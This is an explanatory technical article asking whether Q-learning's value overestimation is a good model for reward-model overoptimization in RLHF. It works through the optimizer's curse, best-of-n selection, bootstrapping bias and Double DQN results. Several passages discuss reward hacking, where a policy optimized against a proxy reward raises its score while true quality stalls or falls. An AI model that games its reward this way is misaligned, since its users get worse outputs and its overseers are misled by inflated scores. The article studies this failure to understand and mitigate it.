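# Is value overestimation a good model of reward-model overoptimization?

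## Two learned scores and the question of whether they fail alike

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. The agent often can't observe the quantity its designers care about when it has to choose, because that quantity lies in the future or in a person's judgement, so it relies on a learned score. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, learns a score for each action that estimates how much reward the action will eventually bring. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT and many later language models, uses a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score how good a response is.

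Learned values and reward-model scores can both be too high for the outputs that optimization picks. Some researchers now use terms from Q-learning to describe how reward models fail, and propose remedies borrowed from Q-learning. Whether they are right depends on how each method works.

### Action values and the Q-learning target

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s'. In an Atari game, for example, the state is the last few frames on the screen. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards.

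The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy would only have to pick the highest-valued action each time. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After every step it moves the old estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s', a')

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [target − Q(s, a)]

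The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state, and η is a step size.

A worked example in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a column of three squares, with S1 at the top and S3 at the bottom. Moving down from S3 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and every other move gives a reward of 0. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size η is 1. In the first episode, the agent eventually moves down from S3, so Q(S3, down) becomes 1. In the second, it moves down from S2 to S3. The best estimate at S3 is now 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and Q(S2, down) becomes 0.9. In the third, the same calculation gives S1 a value of 0.81. If the step size had been 0.5 for the update to Q(S2, down), that estimate would have risen only halfway to its target, to 0.45.

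The 0.9 came from the value estimate at S3, since the agent collected no reward on the way from S2 to S3. Training one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It works well here because the estimate at S3 is correct. If Q(S3, up) had mistakenly been 1.5, the maximum at S3 would have been 1.5 and the target for S2 would have been 1.35.

Atari games have too many possible screens for a table of values, so the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one value per action.

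### From human comparisons to a reward model

In RLHF, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat each prompt as an independent problem with one choice and one reward. Each token (a word or piece of a word) can also be treated as an action, with the text so far as the state. The reward model usually scores only the finished response, so in both views there is a single learned reward at the end.

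Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give a clear example of the whole procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wanted a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on human-written summaries. This gave them the reference policy, the model from which optimization starts.

Next they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the reference policy, and paid labelers to pick the better summary in each pair. The public dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write an ideal one themselves.

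The team then fitted the reward model. They took the fine-tuned language model, added an output that gives a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

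Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training maximizes the average log probability that the model assigns to the labelers' choices. When one response leads by one point, the loss on that pair is 0.31 if the labeler picks it and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other. In the second case, the training step pushes the two scores towards each other.

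The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Adding 100 to every score would not change any predicted choice. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0. This matters for any comparison with Q-learning, where an action value is in units of reward and can be checked by running the policy and adding up the rewards. To check a reward model's score, one needs a separate measure of quality and must first put both on a common scale.

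### Optimizing against the reward model

Once they have a reward model, developers look for responses that it scores highly. The standard training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. It samples outputs and raises the probability of those that scored well, without computing a maximum over all possible outputs. PPO keeps each update small and also trains a value function, a second network that predicts future reward. Comparing a sample's reward with this prediction shows whether the sample did better than expected.

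A policy that drifts far from its starting point may produce text unlike anything the reward model has seen. Developers measure the drift by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y sampled from π

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the new policy gives only responses that together had a probability of one tenth under the reference policy, and keeps their relative probabilities the same. Each of these responses is then ten times as likely as before, and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

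Most RLHF systems subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximizes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

with β setting the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned.

Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy. One samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy is

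KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The formula can be derived from u, the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response equals or beats on score. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the highest-scoring draws gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

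The argument assumes that ties and repeated responses are rare. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close for long free-form responses and moderate n. It grows slowly with n, reaching about 5.9 nats at a thousand samples.

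### Two failures and why people compare them

Value overestimation is the upward bias in action values that comes from maximizing over noisy estimates. The maximum in the target is more likely to select an action whose value the agent has overestimated than one whose value it has underestimated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) found this bias in DQN on Atari games.

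Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward (the reward model's score) so far that the true reward (the quality the score is meant to measure) levels off or falls. The proxy reward can keep rising throughout, so training can appear to be going well. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human labelers. Because human labels are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stands in for the true reward. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and supplied the labels for training proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

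In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, and the problem is what the proxy measures.

One reason to compare the two failures is that both involve fitting a model of the objective and then optimizing against that model. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the optimizer's curse to this procedure. The curse is that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Lecturers use the same idea to introduce the bias in Q-learning, and RPI's *Q-Learning* slides list Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper on the curse as reading for that purpose.

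Other work links value overestimation and reward-model overoptimization more directly. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that reward models overrate some responses unlike their training data, and that the value function trained on those rewards then becomes severely overestimated. They borrow a remedy from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, and assign the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data does not support. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also attributes overoptimization to overestimation in the proxy reward, and proposes pessimism, which means lowering uncertain estimates. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) recasts RLHF as an action-value problem and shows that optimizing its objective is equivalent,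 in a specific sense, to optimizing a modified version of PPO's.

The question matters in practice because researchers have worked on overestimation in Q-learning since the early 1990s and have developed remedies for it. If reward models fail for the same reason, developers of language models can use those remedies too. If the similarity is superficial, a borrowed remedy may do nothing or may do harm. Too much pessimism, for instance, leads training to exclude good policies along with bad ones.

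### Three tests of the analogy

A good model of overoptimization should make predictions that could turn out wrong. Three of them matter here.

**Does the analogy predict overstatement?** Overstatement is the estimated value of what optimization selected minus its true value. If training raises the proxy reward by 2 points and the gold reward, on the same scale, by 1.2, the overstatement is 0.8. Gao and colleagues track this gap between proxy and gold scores and interpret it as how far actual reward falls short of predicted reward. Predicting overstatement is the easiest test for the analogy to pass, because selecting by almost any imperfect score produces some overstatement.

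Overestimation alone does not imply a fall in true reward. In the example just given, the policy still improved, but by less than predicted. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a definition that captures a fall: an update from policy π to policy π' induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward and lowers the expected return under the intended reward. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every action value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the agent behaves as before. The same holds for a constant added to every reward-model score. Damage comes from errors that differ between options, so the analogy has to predict when they differ enough to make true reward fall. The definition also concerns single updates, and a policy that has passed its peak in true reward can still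 be better than the reference policy.

**Does the analogy predict which remedies work?** Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by selecting an action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same data and optimized either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If overestimation and overoptimization share a mechanism, a remedy for one should also work for the other, and the analogy should explain any exceptions. This is the most demanding test. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, is already a reason to expect trouble from optimizing a proxy, but it doesn't predict whether a second network will help.

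Any of these predictions could fail because of five differences between the methods.

| | Q-learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets for the score | Rewards plus the agent's own later estimates (bootstrapping) | Human comparisons; the reward model usually stays fixed during optimization |
| Source of error | Random rewards, limited networks, estimates that are still changing | Limited and noisy comparisons, labelers' biases, responses unlike the training data |
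| Selection | An exact maximum (argmax) over the available actions | A policy gradient on sampled responses, or the best of n samples |
| Restraint on optimization | No penalty for leaving a reference policy | Usually a KL penalty in PPO; the size of n in best-of-n |
| Starting point | Typically zeros or random weights | A pretrained and fine-tuned language model |

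## How choosing the highest estimate selects its errors

Q-learning, when it computes its target, and best-of-n both take several imperfect estimates and keep the highest. The optimizer's curse arises because an option can have the highest estimate because it is good, because its estimate is too high, or, often, for both reasons.

### Why the winner disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option, such as each way to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose n options have true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. An option's true value is the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Each estimate is unbiased, so if the analysts could repeat their study many times, their estimates of option i would average μᵢ. Smith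 and Winkler proved that, on average, the chosen option's estimate is still at least as high as its true value. They call the average overstatement the expected disappointment.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Compare the chosen option with the truly best one, which the analysts cannot identify. The chosen option has the highest estimate of all, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the best option. Its true value is at most as high. Subtracting gives

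V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever there is some chance that another option's estimate is higher than the best option's. The proof does not require normal distributions, and the errors on different options may be correlated.

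Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who always picked the first option would not be disappointed on average. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The figure is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The disappointment scales with the size of the errors, so for three equal options it averages 85% of the errors' standard deviation.

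The same arithmetic applies to Q-learning, which uses the highest estimated action value in its target. If a state has ten equally good actions and the agent's estimates have errors of this kind, that maximum exceeds the true value by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, even though each estimate is right on average.

Options that really differ in value reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler spaced the three true values evenly and kept the errors at a standard deviation of 1. A mistake in their simulation made the published disappointments too small, and their 2007 correction gives these figures:

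| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the analyst chooses correctly almost three times out of four but still overestimates the value of the chosen option by about half a standard deviation.

Errors shared by all options also weaken the curse. For example, every plan for an oil field may rest on the same guess about how much oil there is. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is too high by d/2 on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time,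 so the average error is zero. Likewise, a reward model's errors contribute to the curse only if they differ between responses.

These errors don't make picking the highest estimate a bad decision. In the example with three worthless options, the analyst loses nothing by choosing any of them. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same point about decision trees in his blog post *The optimizer's curse*, writing that the optimizer may be choosing well even though the naive estimate of the results is too optimistic.

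### How much of a high score is real

With normal distributions, one can calculate how much of a winning score is error. Let X be the true value of a randomly sampled response and Z the error in its score, so that the score is C = X + Z. Assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed with means of zero. Among responses with score c, the average true value is then

E[X | C = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

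We call the fraction b and derive the formula from X − bC. The covariance of X with C is Var(X), because Z is independent of X. The covariance of X − bC with C is therefore Var(X) − b(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero by the definition of b. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − bC averages zero at every score. X therefore averages bc among responses that score c.

If true values and errors have the same variance, b is one half. A response with a score of 3 then has a true value of 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is error. Low scores are too low by the same proportion, so a response with a score of −3 has a true value of −1.5 on average. This is consistent with the assumption that the scores are unbiased, which means that errors average zero among responses of a given quality. The average error is positive among responses with a given high score because positive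 errors make high scores more likely.

Gao and colleagues use this identity to describe regressional Goodhart, one of four ways a measure can fail when people optimize it in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Gao and colleagues interpret the identity to mean that optimization pressure divides between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. Their proof also shows that the formula is a close approximation when the errors are not normal, provided that true values are normal and the errors stay within a narrow range.

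An important consequence is that expected true value rises with the score. Optimizing harder gives a smaller gain than the score suggests, but still a gain. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that this does not depend on true values being normal. If the errors are normal, independent of true value and equal in spread, and true values have any distribution within fixed limits, the slope is

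d E[X | C = c] / dc = Var(X | C = c) / Var(Z)

The numerator is the variance in true value among responses with score c. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected true value never falls as the score rises. When true values are also normal, the slope is b at every score.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analysts first choose a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before they see the estimates. They also describe how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior distribution for each option, and the analysts choose the option with the highest posterior mean. For normal distributions and a prior mean of m,

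posterior mean = m + b(V − m)

This correction moves the estimate towards m, keeping only a fraction b of its distance from m, so statisticians call it shrinkage. With m = 0 and b = 1/2, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 1.5, as in the regression formula.

This works even though the analysts still pick the highest of several numbers. Smith and Winkler, in a passage discussed in the comments on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, attribute this to conditioning. A raw estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the analysts know the estimates when they choose, not the true values. They therefore need a number that is right on average given the estimates, which the posterior mean is. Because the estimates already determine which option will win, learning the winner adds no information, and the posterior mean needs no further correction.

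If all options have the same prior and the same error variance, then m and b are the same for all of them, and shrinkage keeps the options in their original order. In a best-of-n system, shrinkage would then lower the predicted quality of the winning response without changing which response the user receives. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so any transformation that preserves the ranking leaves the choice unchanged. Shrinkage can change the choice if the options have different priors or if some estimates are noisier than others. It can also matter when the system optimizes the score together with another term. In PPO with a KL penalty, halving every reward-model score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty coefficient β.

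So a correction can remove overestimation completely and leave the output unchanged. A correction borrowed from Q-learning or decision analysis can affect the output only if it changes the ranking of responses, not just the forecast.

The correction also depends on knowing b. Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker would get the probability distributions. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who address the same bias in large online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor to reduce that sensitivity. In the normal model, if b is really 0.5 but the analysts believe it is 0.8, they shrink an estimate of 2.5 to 2.0, when the right figure is 1.25.

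Shrinkage can work well when the errors are measurable. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions, which gave them a good estimate of its true effect. When they selected rewrites on only 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average rewrite in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

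They then estimated a shrinkage factor from the scores alone, without the 600 questions. Applying it to the winners' measured leads brought the average lead within 0.6 points of the true average. With 16 questions and no shrinkage, the average was off by 5.0 points. The normal formula was less accurate where a few rewrites had extreme effects, and it overstated the scores' reliability there.

Hu and Tang could use the variation between questions to estimate how large the errors were likely to be, because the errors came from which questions happened to be in the set. A reward model's errors are harder to measure. Scoring a response again gives the same number with the same error, so developers need human labels or a gold reward model to find b.

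### Best-of-n as a choice among noisy scores

Best-of-n with a reward model is the closest match to Smith and Winkler's problem. The sampled responses are the options, the reward-model scores are the estimates, and the system picks the response with the highest score (an exact argmax). Liu and colleagues describe the reward model here as a reranker rather than a training objective. The system chooses once and does not use the choice to update any score or policy. Q-learning also takes a maximum but uses it as a training target for other estimates (bootstrapping), while PPO takes no maximum.

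Any filter that favours high estimates selects errors, even without taking a maximum over many options. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single proposed change that is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. The loop accepts the change only if it appears to be an improvement, which happens about 16% of the time. When the change is accepted, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

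In decision analysis, the error varies because another study of the same option would give a different estimate. A reward model's error on a given response is fixed, so the error varies only because the policy samples different responses. Even a consistent bias can therefore act as noise. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers and underrates short ones, and length is unrelated to quality. Its errors then average zero among equally good answers, as the theory requires, and best-of-n will tend to pick long ones.

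Suppose true values and errors both have a variance of 1. Scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.5. Since b is one half, the winner's true value averages about 1.25. The regression formula still applies after selection because the responses are independent, so once the winner's own score is known, the losers' scores add no information about its true value.

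| Responses sampled (n) | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner | True value if a perfect judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At n = 1,000 the score is about 4.6 and the true value about 2.3, so the overstatement has grown from 1.25 to 2.3. A developer who trusted the score would expect twice the improvement that users get. But true value also rises throughout the table, so the only reason to stop early is to save computing time. The noise matters because it makes selection less efficient. At every n, choosing by the noisy score achieves 71% of the true value that a perfect judge would achieve. With 16 responses, that is about as good as a perfect judge choosing from six.

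The gains also slow down. Going from 16 responses to 1,000 takes more than sixty times as much sampling but does not quite double the true value. For very large n, the largest of n standard normal draws averages about √(2 log n). Hu and Tang caution against using that approximation for small n. For four draws it gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03.

In general, with σ for the standard deviation of the scores and κₙ for the average of the largest of n standard normal draws,

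winning score = σκₙ

true value = bσκₙ

overstatement = (1 − b)σκₙ

A noisier reward model has a larger σ and a smaller b, so it selects worse responses and gives them higher scores. Increasing the error variance from 1 to 4 raises the winning score at n = 16 from 2.5 to 3.9 and lowers the winning response's true value from 1.25 to 0.79. Comparing two reward models by the scores of their winning responses could therefore favour the worse model.

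These results rest on three assumptions about the errors.

- **They are unbiased.** This is the least important of the three for the choice itself, since a constant error in every score leaves the ranking as it was.
- **They are independent of true value.** Suppose instead that the reward model tends to overrate bad responses and underrate good ones, so that error and true value have a correlation of −0.5, while both variances stay at 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses is then worth about 0.88 on average instead of 1.25.
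- **They are equally spread for all responses.** Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that more sampling can eventually make accuracy fall if wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones.

The numbers in the table also depend on assuming normal distributions and independently sampled responses. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall as they optimized harder, which cannot happen under these assumptions. They concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect occurred.

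## How bootstrapping compounds value errors in Q-learning

Unlike best-of-n, Q-learning uses the maximum estimate in one state to train the estimate for the state before it. An error in that maximum becomes part of the earlier state's estimate and can then affect the maximum there.

### How far one target is too high

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, first analysed this bias. They wanted to know why Q-learning often failed when a neural network replaced the table of values, even if the network could represent good values. Suppose that a state has m actions with the same true value, and that the network's errors on them are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The target is then too high, on average, by

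γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The formula follows from the spacing of random points. The m errors divide the interval from −ε to ε into m + 1 gaps that average 2ε/(m + 1) in length. The highest error lies one gap below ε, so it averages ε − 2ε/(m + 1), or ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). The target multiplies the maximum by γ.

The bias is largest when the actions' true values are equal, so the formula is an upper bound for errors of this kind. If the best action is better than the second best by more than 2ε, it always has the highest estimate and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near the bound in navigation tasks, where several movements often lead to equally good places. They expected a smaller bias in games, where few moves are good.

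van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that assumes nothing about how the errors arise. A state again has m ≥ 2 actions with the same true value V. The errors sum to zero across the actions, and their mean square is C > 0. Then

max Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

This holds for every set of estimates that meets the conditions, not just on average, and the errors need not be independent. To prove it, let b = √(C/(m − 1)), suppose every error is below b, and let k be the number of positive errors. Then k is at most m − 1, because the errors sum to zero. The positive errors total less than kb, and so do the sizes of the negative ones. The squares of the positive errors therefore sum to less than kb², and those of the negative errors to less than (kb)². Together, the squares sum to less than k(k + 1)b², which is at most mC. But the conditions require the squares to sum to mC, so at least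 one error is b or more.

With ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is too high by at least 1/3, and by exactly 1/3 when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low. Because the bound has to allow for such lopsided cases, it falls as the number of actions grows, but with independent errors the typical overestimate rises.

The theorem covers errors from any source. Thrun and Schwartz had studied errors from function approximators such as neural networks, and *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) had studied errors from random environments. The later paper by van Hasselt and colleagues includes an example with no randomness. In each state, all ten actions have the same true value, and a separate polynomial estimates each action's value. The team fitted each polynomial to the exact true values at a few states, leaving out different states for different actions. The highest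 of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. More flexible polynomials, which passed through every sampled point, made the overestimates larger because they were less accurate between the points.

### How the bias builds up

Take ε = 1, m = 10 and γ = 0.99. One update adds a bias of 0.99 × 9/11 = 0.81. Now consider the state one step earlier, and suppose that it also has ten equally good actions. Its target inherits 0.99 × 0.81 from the later estimate and adds a further 0.81 through its own maximum, which makes 1.61. Continuing backwards gives:

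| Updates in the chain | Overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 500 | 80 |
| No end | 81 |

If every later state adds the same bias, the overestimate B satisfies B = 0.81 + 0.99B, so B = 0.81/(1 − 0.99) = 81.

This limit is idealized because it requires ten equally good actions in every state, errors that never shrink and a task that never ends. In most real tasks, some states have a clear best action, and estimates improve with experience. Still, errors of at most 1 have produced an overestimate of 81 in this example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that no true value can exceed 100 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99. With γ = 0.9, the limit on the overestimate would be only 7.4.

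*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) shows the same effect in a small simulation. With normally distributed, zero-mean noise added to the action values in the target, Q-learning settled on values higher than the optimal ones.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give a more general account of how errors accumulate. Training rarely makes an estimate match its target exactly. Let δ, the temporal-difference (TD) error, be the amount by which the expected target exceeds the estimate:

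Q(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γE[Q(s₁, a₁)] − δ₀

The value at s₁ obeys the same equation, as does the value at s₂. Substituting each into the one before gives

Q(s₀, a₀) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

So a learned value equals the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of future TD errors. An estimate that is always 0.81 above its target has δ = −0.81 at every step, which again gives an overestimate of 81.

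How quickly the errors build up depends on whether they tend to cancel. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava et al., 2026) shows this for a task without discounting. If the errors average zero and are at most weakly correlated, the typical error in a value grows with the square root of the number of steps remaining. If they all have the same sign and a similar size, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the error reaches about 10 times the one-step error in the first case and 100 times in the second. Discounting limits both kinds of growth. With γ = 0.99, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 accumulate to a standard deviation of about 7, while a constant error of 1 accumulates to 100. Q-learning's maximum over actions is harmful because it turns errors that would partly cancel into errors that are mostly overestimates.

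Training loss is a poor measure of this problem because it captures one-step errors, not their sum. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated combination lock. At each of 256 to 4,096 positions, the agent must choose the correct one of two actions, and a mistake sends it back to the start. The team trained one DQN with the usual one-step target and another whose target summed 64 steps of actual rewards before adding an estimated value. The two agents matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

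This experiment is evidence that bootstrapping accumulates errors, but it doesn't show that the maximum causes them. Xu and colleagues note that in a task where every reward is negative, a network that shrinks its values towards zero overestimates them at every step, even without taking a maximum.

Generalization can cause upward errors too. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in DQN-like agents. Successive screens in a game look alike, so raising an action's value on one screen also raises its value on the next. If the action earned a reward, repeated training can make it the highest-valued action on the next screen. The maximum then selects it, which raises the target, and the next update raises both values again. If the two values rise together, they approach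 r/(1 − γ), the value of collecting the reward r at every step forever. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100.

Chen and colleagues looked for this loop in the Atari game *Alien*. They found that the action in a stored step was unusually often also the highest-valued action on the next screen. That fits their explanation, but moving in the same direction for several steps often makes sense in a maze game, so this pattern alone doesn't establish that the loop was responsible.

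### When overestimation changes what the agent does

Overestimating every action by the same amount does not change the agent's choices. But bootstrapping rarely produces such a uniform error, because the bias depends on how many actions a state has, how close their values are and how many updates lie ahead.

Suppose an agent must choose between two moves that earn no immediate reward. The left move leads to a state with one action, worth 10. The right move leads to a state with ten actions, each worth 9.5. The errors in the value estimates are uniform between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.99. On average, the target for moving left is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which is correct. The target for moving right is 0.99 × (9.5 + 0.82), or about 10.2, but the true value is 9.4. An agent that learns these averages will move right and lose about half a point.

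The error can then spread. The state where the agent makes this choice now appears to be worth 10.2 instead of 9.9, so moves that lead to it also look too good. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that bootstrapping propagates wrong information about which states are more valuable. In the simplest model of best-of-n, all scores had equally large errors and picking the highest score was still the best choice. In Q-learning, however, the agent compares values that have accumulated different amounts of bias.

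*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that if Q-learning settles on stable average values despite noisy updates, those values are exactly optimal for a modified task. The modified task adds the average bias of updates in each state to that state's reward. Ren and colleagues call these additions imaginary rewards. In the example with an overestimate of 81, the agent behaves as if it received an extra 0.81 at every step.

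If the task never ends and the imaginary reward is the same everywhere, every policy gains equally, so the best policy stays the best. If the imaginary reward is larger in some states than in others, the agent has a reason to seek those states out. If the task can end, even a constant imaginary reward can change the policy, because the agent receives it only while the task continues.

Thrun and Schwartz analysed a task of this last kind, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. With γ = 0.9, the last three actions on the best path have true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If each state has five actions and errors are up to 0.3, each bootstrapped update can add 0.9 × 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.18. The final action keeps its value of 1 because the episode ends there and its target contains no maximum. The action before it rises to 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08, and the one before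 that to 0.9 × 1.08 + 0.18, or about 1.15, so the estimated values now increase with distance from the goal.

They proved that the order reverses in this way when γ > 1/(1 + c), where c = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). Here c is 0.2, so the threshold is about 0.83. At γ = 0.9, an agent that wanders forever collects an imaginary reward of 0.18 per step, which is worth 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8, while finishing the task is worth only 1. The threshold is the discount factor at which wandering and finishing are worth the same.

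The proof assumes the largest possible bias at every step, so Thrun and Schwartz ran experiments with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their most successful method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. A higher discount factor also makes neighbouring states closer in value and harder to tell apart, so overestimation may not have been the only cause. One of the less successful networks provided more direct evidence of overestimation. Its learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, even though no true value could exceed 1.

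### Overestimation in Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this happens in a successful system. They trained DQN on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each, which took about a week per game on one graphics processor. The setting was favourable to Q-learning in some respects, because the network was flexible and the games were deterministic, so random rewards could not mislead the agent.

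During training, the team regularly ran the agent for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest estimated action value in each state it visited. To find the true value, they ran the best learned policy after training and added up the discounted rewards it earned from each visited state. The two figures should have been about equal at the end of training, but DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by amounts that varied widely and were sometimes vast.

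The worst cases included *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, where the team had to plot the value estimates on a logarithmic scale. In both games, the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began. The timing alone doesn't show that overestimation caused the drop, since some other instability in training might have damaged both the estimates and the play. But the team also trained Double DQN, which adapts Double Q-learning to DQN by having a second network evaluate the selected action, and learning in these games was much more stable with otherwise identical settings. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, the final score in *Asterix* rose from 70% to 180%.

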